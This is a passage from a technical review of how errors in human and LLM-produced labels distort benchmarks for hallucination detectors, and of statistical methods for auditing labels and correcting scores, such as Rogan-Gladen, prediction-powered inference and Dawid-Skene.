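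Systematic errors can reverse the order. In the earlier example, the search missed support for 2% of true claims about famous people and 40% of true claims about obscure ones. Suppose the labeler always recognises a wrong claim:

| Claim | Chance of being wrong | Chance of the label "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| About a famous person | 30% | 31% |
| About an obscure person | 5% | 43% |

A detector trained on these labels will learn to score the second claim higher, although that claim is six times less likely to be wrong. With more data of the same kind, the detector will learn this wrong order more precisely.

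Experiments give this distinction some support. Chen and colleagues cite 2022 research by Dawei Zhu and others on BERT, an older language model often used to classify text. BERT was robust to random label errors but vulnerable to errors that depended on the text, and methods for handling faulty labels did not always help.

A detector can also learn to recognise traces of how a benchmark's errors were produced. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on HaluEval's machine-made errors, it reached an F1 of 0.996 on that benchmark's test set. The same method reached only 0.67 and 0.66 on two benchmarks with natural errors. The detector had probably learned to recognise text written to be false, which helps little in finding ordinary mistakes.

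### TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues built the second of those benchmarks, TRIVIA+, partly to study faulty labels. It has 3,224 answers from three language models to questions that come with reference material, in one case 94,000 characters long. Annotators labeled each sentence, and an answer counts as hallucinated if the reference material contradicts or does not mention something in it. By this rule, 35% of the answers are hallucinated.

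The labels measure faithfulness to the article, because annotators were instructed to mark a sentence "supported" if the article backed it, even if the sentence was clearly wrong. The task was also difficult enough that, after training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate and pairs who agreed were 89% accurate, so the final human labels probably contain some errors too.

Chen and colleagues then made four faulty versions of the labels:

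- **LLM labels** come from a language model that compared each answer with the article.
- **Dissenting worker** labels replace the final labels with those of a randomly chosen annotator wherever the two differ, adding more annotators if necessary.
- **Dissenting label** versions replace randomly chosen final labels with a label from someone who disagreed.
- **Random flips** reverse a random share of the labels.

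The paper gives an error rate of 15% for all four, but it also reports that only 74.9% of the LLM labels were correct.

In the first experiment, the detectors stayed the same and only the test labels changed. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers sampled from a model. The few-shot judge uses the LLM judge's prompt plus three examples that had been misclassified, and the optimised judge uses an automatically improved version of the few-shot prompt. The fine-tuned detector had learned from the human labels. The table shows F1:

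| Detector | Human labels | LLM labels | Dissenting worker | Dissenting label | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| LLM judge | 0.69 | not given | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Few-shot judge | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Optimised judge | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned detector | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The few-shot judge's F1 rises from 0.69 to 0.93 when LLM labels replace the human ones. The LLM judge has the same prompt and accuracy as the labeler, so they are evidently the same system. The 0.93 therefore mostly reflects how little three added examples changed the judge's verdicts, and is almost no evidence of how well the judge finds hallucinations.

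The smaller gains need a different explanation. The LLM judge's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 47% of the answers, compared with 35% for the human labels, and a higher share of "hallucinated" labels tends to raise F1. The fine-tuned detector's F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.71, but its accuracy fell from 73% to 69%. The few-shot judge's accuracy rose from 74% to 93%. Only the two detectors derived from the labeler matched its labels better than the human ones. (The thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector were chosen to maximise F1 on the test set, so their accuracies are less comparable.)

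Randomly flipping labels lowered every detector's F1 by 0.04 to 0.09, while using the dissenting worker's labels made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because people disagree mainly about hard cases, where detectors also make mistakes in both directions, whereas random flips also affect easy cases that detectors usually get right.

The second experiment changed the training labels and tested every detector on the human labels:

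| Training labels | Fine-tuned detector, F1 | Few-shot judge, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.663 | 0.692 |
| LLM | 0.643 | not given |
| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 0.692 |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 0.685 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.687 |

Faulty training labels lowered the fine-tuned detector's score by only 0.02 to 0.03. The few-shot judge's score fell even less because the judge uses only three labeled examples. With 645 test answers, some of these differences could be due to chance. The fine-tuned detector was also fairly weak to begin with, so faulty labels might lower a better detector's score by more.

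Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that label errors that depend on the answer significantly hinder detection, in contrast to random errors. Their training results don't support this. Random flips did as much damage as the other kinds, and Chen and colleagues report no significant difference between them.

Neither experiment both trained and tested a detector on LLM labels. That setup is the usual one for probes, and it would raise the score of a detector that had learned the labeler's mistakes. Testing the detector trained on LLM labels against both sets of labels would show how much of its score came from repeating those mistakes.

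### Reusing labels for new models and detectors

Labels are expensive to produce, so researchers reuse them. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for each of five language models and tested it on answers from the other four. AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the probe's own model. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own answers.

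Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly capture signs of factuality that different models share. This is reasonable, but Claude labeled the answers of all five models. If Claude tends to flag obscure details whichever model wrote them, a probe that learned this tendency would transfer between models just as well.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the released labels to train a small neural network as a more flexible probe. On LongFact answers from Qwen2.5-7B, it reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for their linear probe. They trained and tested on Claude's labels for this dataset and report no new check of them. A more flexible probe can fit both real errors and Claude's labeling habits more closely, and the higher AUC doesn't show which accounts for the gain. On the medical answers, the linear probe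 had a slightly higher AUC.

Other researchers make their own labels with a single judge. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) studies models that send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Its detector uses signals such as how evenly the model spreads its choice over the experts. The judge, GLM-5.1, labeled both the training and test answers. The best version of the detector reached an average AUC of 0.91 for whole answers from one model.

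The judge had to compare each answer with supplied evidence, and this produced some wrong labels. When asked who had won a director's award, a model correctly answered "Greta Gerwig". The evidence identified the winner only as the director of "Barbie", and the judge labeled the answer hallucinated, probably because Gerwig's name was missing. A detector trained on such labels learns to flag true details that are not in the source.

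Some of the test sets were also very unbalanced. On each of two datasets, the judge labeled only 19 of 400 answers from the smaller model, OLMoE, as free of hallucination. On one of these, perplexity had an AUC of 0.05, so reversing its scores would give 0.95. Fonseca and colleagues report 0.93 for their best detector on the same answers. Some simple property of the text, perhaps its length, may therefore predict the judge's labels. Fonseca and colleagues compared the labels with human judgments but acknowledge that the comparison was small.

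A monitor that works on new models would reduce the need for new labels. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) trained one on attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The study trained the monitor on five models and tested it on a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. The average AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for a method based on token probabilities.

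RAGTruth covered only some of the six models, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B label answers from the others. They also tested the monitor on answers from two unseen models in Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark with human labels, where it averaged 0.68, compared with 0.60 for token probabilities. This is better evidence that the monitor finds real errors, because the test labels came from different labelers than the training labels, but the test had only 107 answers.

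### A guarantee about the judge's verdicts

Conformal filtering removes doubtful claims from an answer and promises that, for a chosen share of answers, everything left is supported. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied it to answers based on up to three rounds of document search. The method works as follows:

1. A language model splits a set of calibration answers into claims and labels each one.
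2. Each claim gets a score for how closely a retrieved document matches both the question and the claim.
3. For each answer, the method finds the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are labeled supported.
4. It sorts these thresholds and picks one high enough for the target share of answers. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, this is the highest of the 30.
5. In new answers, it removes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold.

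The guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the calibration answers and that the labels are correct. Rehman and Yeh tested it with two language models on three datasets, using 60 questions from each. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers had only supported claims. With filtering at a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% did.

The filter achieved this by deleting most of the text. It kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claim. For GPT-4o-mini on questions from Google searches, 96.4% of answers met the standard, but only 9.7% still had any text, and 72% of those were fully supported.

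The judge can also mislabel claims. In each experiment, the same model wrote the answers, split them into claims and labeled the claims for both calibration and testing. The reported 95.8% to 97.2% is therefore the share of answers that passed the model's own check. Rehman and Yeh acknowledge that systematic errors by the judge would make the target less meaningful.

Suppose half of the filtered answers are empty, 45% have text that the judge fully accepts, and 5% contain a claim it rejects. The measured share of answers without a false claim is then exactly 95%. If one in ten of the accepted answers with text contains a false claim that the judge missed, the true share is at most 90.5%. More calibration answers labeled by the same judge would not reveal the difference. If the judge is too strict, the filter removes more true claims than it needs to, but the remaining answers contain false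 claims less often than the guarantee allows.

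## Checking labels and correcting for their errors

Researchers can estimate how often a labeler errs by having people independently check a few hundred of its labels, and they can use those checks to correct a benchmark's results.

### An audit that finds both kinds of mistake

A labeler can flag a correct claim or pass a wrong one, so auditors need a random sample of the claims it flagged and another of the claims it passed. If the labeler also chose what to check, as Claude did when it marked entities, auditors must also read some complete answers to look for errors it never marked.

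Suppose a labeler flags 2,880 of 10,000 claims, and auditors check 200 from each group:

| Labeler's verdict | Claims | Wrong claims among the 200 audited | Estimated wrong claims in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,880 | 112 (56%) | 1,613 |
| Passed | 7,120 | 11 (5.5%) | 392 |

The benchmark therefore has about 2,005 wrong claims, and the labeler flagged 1,613 of them, a recall of 80%. It also flagged 1,267 of the 7,995 right claims, a false positive rate of 16%. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group is necessary because simply pooling the 400 audited claims would give a recall of 91% and a false positive rate of 32%.

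The recall estimate depends heavily on the 11 missed errors. The 95% interval for the share of passed claims that are wrong runs from 3.1% to 9.6%, and that uncertainty alone means recall could be between 70% and 88%. To estimate recall more precisely, auditors should devote most of any extra checks to passed claims.

Auditors should not see the labeler's verdict, the reasons for it, or any detector's score. For each claim, they should record their own verdict, the passage they relied on, its source and date, and the searches they tried if they found nothing. A second reviewer can then tell a misreading from missing evidence or an ambiguous claim. Auditors also need to search more thoroughly than the labeler did.

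An audit of labels applies only to the kind of text it covers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trains detectors on labels from GPT-5 mini and checks that model's judgments against human labels on TruthfulQA. GPT-5 mini missed 0.46% of the wrong answers and flagged 8.5% of the correct ones as wrong. The paper warns that this does not establish the accuracy of the labels for the long LongFact answers, which GPT-5 mini checked from memory alone.

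### Why reviewing only disputed labels is not enough

Checking only the labels that a second labeler disputes saves money, but it gives only a minimum for the first labeler's error rate. Suppose two labelers disagree on 150 of 1,000 claims, and reviewers find that the first was wrong on 60 of the 150. The first labeler's error rate is then at least 6%, but it could be higher, because both labelers may be wrong on some of the 850 claims where they agree.

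Checking a random sample of the agreed claims solves this problem. If reviewers check 100 and find 4 wrong, the estimate is 34 wrong labels among all 850, which raises the total to 94, or 9.4%. The 95% interval is about 7% to 14%.

Medical researchers call the practice of retesting only disputed cases "discrepancy analysis". A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, says that it is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of a new test for respiratory infections, a third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disputed results. The researchers did not change any result, partly because they had used the third test only on disputed samples.

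Reviewing disputes is still a good way to find wrong labels to fix. The audit-then-score procedure for research reports and the cleaning of 14 older benchmarks both worked this way.

### Correcting the share of wrong claims

If researchers already know a labeler's recall r and false positive rate f, they can correct the share of claims it flags. Let p be the true share of wrong claims. The labeler flags r × p of all claims correctly and f × (1 − p) by mistake, so the flagged share is q = r × p + f × (1 − p). Solving for p gives:

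p = (q − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and is common in disease surveys. Obeso and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 80.6% and a false positive rate of 15.8% for Claude. If a labeler with those rates flags 28.8% of claims, the estimated error rate is (0.288 − 0.158) / (0.806 − 0.158), or 20%, which is nearly a third lower than the share it flagged.

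The formula fails if r equals f, since the labeler's flags then contain no information. It can also give impossible estimates, such as −6% if the same labeler flagged only 12% of claims. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) mentions such negative estimates in COVID-19 surveys, but focuses on researchers treating the error rates as exact when they are also estimates.

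Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to LLM judges with an interval that allows for this uncertainty. The approximate variance of the corrected share is:

[q(1 − q)/n + p² × r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (r − f)²

Here n is the number of claims the labeler judged, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of wrong and right claims used to measure r and f. With 10,000 labeled claims and the small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 20% estimate has these intervals:

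| Claims used to measure the error rates | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| Rates known exactly | 18.7% to 21.4% |
| 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right | 16.7% to 23.2% |
| 200 wrong and 200 right | 12.7% to 26.2% |
| 50 wrong and 50 right | 3.7% to 31.3% |

Labeling more claims by machine would hardly narrow the last interval. Most of its width comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, because correct claims far outnumber incorrect ones. For a fixed number of checks, checking almost four correct claims for every incorrect one would narrow the interval most in this example.

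Using 400 human labels to measure the labeler's error rates gives an interval of 7 percentage points on either side of 20%, but using them to estimate the rate directly from randomly chosen claims would narrow that to about 4 points. Correcting a labeler this inaccurate is therefore useful mainly when someone has already measured its error rates. Lee and colleagues also found that human labels alone did better than the corrected judge for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The corrected judge did better on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

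Reusing a labeler's old error rates is risky, however, because the labeler may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose two models both get 20% of their claims wrong, but the second writes about more obscure subjects, so the labeler's false positive rate is 25% on the second model's answers and 15.8% on the first's. The labeler flags 28.8% of the first model's claims and 36.1% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the labeler's error rates on the first model gives 20% and 31%, so the correction widens a false gap from 7 points to 11.

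*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the bias grows in proportion to 1/(r − f). This makes r − f, known as Youden's J, a useful check on a judge. On biology questions from an exam benchmark, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging one model's answers but only 0.09 when judging another's. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing rates between them.

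### Combining many machine labels with a few trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures an automatic labeler's average error directly on a random sample with trusted labels. Suppose people check 500 claims and find 21% of them wrong, while the labeler flags 30% of the same claims, a rate 9 points too high. If the labeler flags 28.8% of another 10,000 claims, subtracting 9 points gives a corrected estimate of 19.8%.

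This correction makes no assumption about why the labeler errs. Its mistakes may cluster on obscure subjects or long answers, as long as the 500 claims are a random sample of the same material. But the extra machine labels may add little. If the labeler caught 85 of the 105 wrong claims in the sample, the interval is about 3.6 points on either side, no narrower than with the 500 trusted labels alone. With less accurate labels it can be wider, a weakness that *PPI++* (2023) addresses. In this case, the improved method amounts to:

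estimate = trusted share in sample + λ × (flagged share in the large set − flagged share in the sample)

The original method sets λ to 1, while setting it to 0 ignores the machine labels. PPI++ chooses the value that gives the narrowest interval, which here is about 0.49. The estimate becomes 20.4%, plus or minus 3.0 points. Combining the 500 trusted labels with the 10,000 machine labels is about as informative as having 730 trusted labels alone.

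Lee and colleagues point out that the method can fail if errors are more or less common in the trusted sample than in the full set. Suppose the sample came from harder prompts, where 40% of claims are wrong. With the error rates used earlier, the labeler's missed errors would nearly cancel its false alarms, and it would flag only 1.7 percentage points too many claims. Subtracting 1.7 from the 28.8% flagged in the full set gives about 27%, when the true rate is 20%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 20%, provided the labeler's recall and false positive rate were the same on both sets.

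A detector's score can be corrected in a similar way. Suppose its AUC against the machine labels is 0.90 on all claims. On 500 audited claims, its AUC is 0.89 against the machine labels and 0.83 against the trusted ones. Subtracting this difference of 0.06 from 0.90 gives a corrected AUC of 0.84. Unlike the shrinkage formula for independent errors, this works even if the detector and the labeler share mistakes. But the audit must be large enough, because with 100 wrong claims and 400 right ones, the trusted AUC alone is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. When comparing two detectors, it is better to correct the difference between their scores on the same claims, because some of the random variation cancels out.

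### Estimating annotator quality without known answers

If several annotators label the same claims, their disagreements contain some information about who is reliable. Dawid and Skene published a method for using it in 1979. It treats the true labels as unknown and alternates between estimating them and estimating the annotators' error rates:

1. Take the majority vote on each claim as a first guess at the truth.
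2. Estimate each annotator's recall and false positive rate against the current guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability that each claim is wrong, giving reliable annotators more weight.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose 20% of claims are wrong. Annotator A has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, while B and C each have 60% recall and a 30% false positive rate. If A calls a claim wrong and the others call it right, the odds that it is wrong are (0.2/0.8) × (0.90/0.05) × (0.40/0.70)², or about 1.5 to 1. The method therefore gives a 60% probability that the claim is wrong, although the majority called it right. Chen and colleagues used Dawid-Skene estimates to drop several weak annotators partway through labeling TRIVIA+.

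The multiplication assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, given a claim's true label. LLM judges' mistakes are often correlated, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that these judges share training data and model families. Suppose three judges, each with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, all call a claim wrong. The probability that it is wrong is 99.5% if their errors are independent, but only 69% if they always make the same mistakes, because they then amount to one judge.

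Shared errors also distort the estimates of annotator quality. If three judges rely on the same incomplete search, they will agree about obscure subjects, and the method will treat their agreement as accuracy. A careful person who finds the missing evidence and disagrees with them will look unreliable. The standard method also assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every claim, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, so it can't account for claims that are hard for everyone.

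Newer methods try to model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) allows for judges that tend to agree for reasons other than the truth. *JABER* (2026) tracks both the chance that a label is correct and the chance that the annotators share a bias, and updates them as new judgments arrive. These methods should reduce overconfidence, but a mistake that every judge makes looks the same as a correct unanimous verdict, so some trusted labels are still necessary. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that using trusted labels to adjust the whole panel's predictions usually works better than using them to pick the most accurate judges.

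### Using models to find wrong labels

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used four language models, each with four prompts, to search for wrong labels in four datasets that test whether a text is consistent with a source. They averaged the models' probabilities to get one verdict and a confidence level for each of 640 examples. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed examples without seeing either the original or the models' labels:

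| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the researchers found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In one example, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the dataset marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it.

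When the models disagreed with a label, the researchers agreed with the models a little under half the time. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they disagreed with were wrong, so confidence is a good guide to which labels to review first. Confidence can also help with training data that nobody has time to review. Reversing or removing the labels that the models confidently disagreed with improved a trained detector by up to 4%, whereas doing the same to random labels did not help.

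Correcting the test labels changed the ranking. GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, moving it from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the original labels, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth. It may have learned mistakes that were scored as correct under the original test labels.

As with the 14 cleaned benchmarks, the corrections favor models like the ones that disputed the labels. The bias may be stronger here, because GPT-4 helped to dispute labels and also appeared in the ranking. The researchers rejected many of the proposals, so some of GPT-4's gain is probably real, but measuring how much would require checking a random sample of the undisputed labels.

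### Testing whether a model can replace annotators

Before handing labeling over to a model, researchers can test whether it agrees with people as well as another person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask for at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, compare how well the model and that annotator agree with the remaining annotators.
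3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's figure is significantly above the annotator's figure minus a margin. The margin reflects the cost of human labels, and is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

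On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting, but no model passed on all of them. A pass depends on how well people do, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-4o matched the majority vote only 38% of the time on a word-association task, but passed because people disagreed too. It failed on a comparison of chatbot conversations, where it matched the majority 68% of the time.

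This is a serious limitation for factual labels. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories such as "right" and "wrong", the ideal judge under their test always predicts the annotators' majority vote. If annotators miss most errors, as they did in Cecil and Freedman's medical dataset, a model that misses the same errors can pass, while one that finds them may fail. Rare errors cause another problem, because a model that labels every claim "right" will agree with annotators on most claims. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant of their test for unbalanced labels.

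The original test also requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking the facts in long documents, where one person can finish only a few documents. Its version of the test repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if it is statistically clear that disagreement (1 − alpha) has risen by less than 10%. If the human alpha is 0.62, this means alpha must clearly stay above about 0.58.

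In November 2026, Omar and colleagues reported results for 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the default prompt and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each model. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if the human annotators' alpha is at least 0.2. The first-pass medical annotators had an alpha of 0.15, so their labels could not justify replacing them with a model. The annotators would first need better instructions or a more thorough way of checking.

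### Rescoring two detectors

Even after an audit, several defensible sets of labels may remain. Researchers can test whether the choice among them affects the evaluation by changing one part of the labeling at a time while keeping the answers and detectors fixed.

Take an invented comparison. Detector A relies on a model's uncertainty, and detector B searches for evidence. They flag the following numbers of claims in a benchmark:

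| Evidence the labeler found | Claims | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the claim | 100 | 60 | 75 |
| Supports the claim | 700 | 70 | 70 |
| Insufficient | 200 | 120 | 40 |

The benchmark originally counts insufficient evidence as an error. Both detectors then flag 10% of the "right" claims, but A catches 180 of the 300 "wrong" ones and B only 115. The researchers rescore them in four ways:

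| Labels | A: recall | A: false positive rate | B: recall | B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 38% | 10% |
| Different decomposer | 58% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Judge from another model family | 57% | 11% | 39% | 10% |
| Claims with insufficient evidence left out | 60% | 10% | 75% | 10% |
| Random sample of 300 claims, checked by people | 61% | 20% | 67% | 12% |

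A still scores higher than B with a new decomposer and a new judge, but this is not strong support for A because neither change supplied any missing evidence. When the unresolved claims are left out, B scores higher. A loses its lead because it had flagged most of those claims as errors, and a human check found that nine in ten of them were true.

A caught 22 of the 36 wrong claims in the human sample and B caught 24, but 36 claims are too few to show which has the higher recall. The difference in false alarms is more convincing, since A flagged 53 of the 264 correct claims and B flagged 32.

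A new decomposer produces different claims, so researchers must trace them back to the same words in the answer or run the detectors again. A new judge should first receive the same claims and evidence as the old one, so that only the verdicts change. A separate run with a fresh search then shows the effect of changing the evidence. If the benchmark includes refusals, researchers also need to test how the treatment of refusals affects the results. *CHORD* (2026) groups them with correct answers, while *The Illusion of Progress* counted them as incorrect in its human check.

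Researchers should also estimate how much the gap between the detectors could vary by chance, by repeatedly resampling whole answers with replacement and recalculating the gap each time. They should resample whole answers because claims from the same answer often share errors. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), a simple word-overlap method had an AUC of 0.84 on one model's short answers, compared with 0.72 for SelfCheckGPT. But each of the two models tested had only 5 to 12 correct answers out of 200, and the 95% intervals were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, so the two methods were statistically tied.

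In the hypothetical comparison, the original labels support only the conclusion that A is better at predicting which claims the labeler will contradict or fail to confirm. B is the better choice for finding false claims without flagging many true ones.
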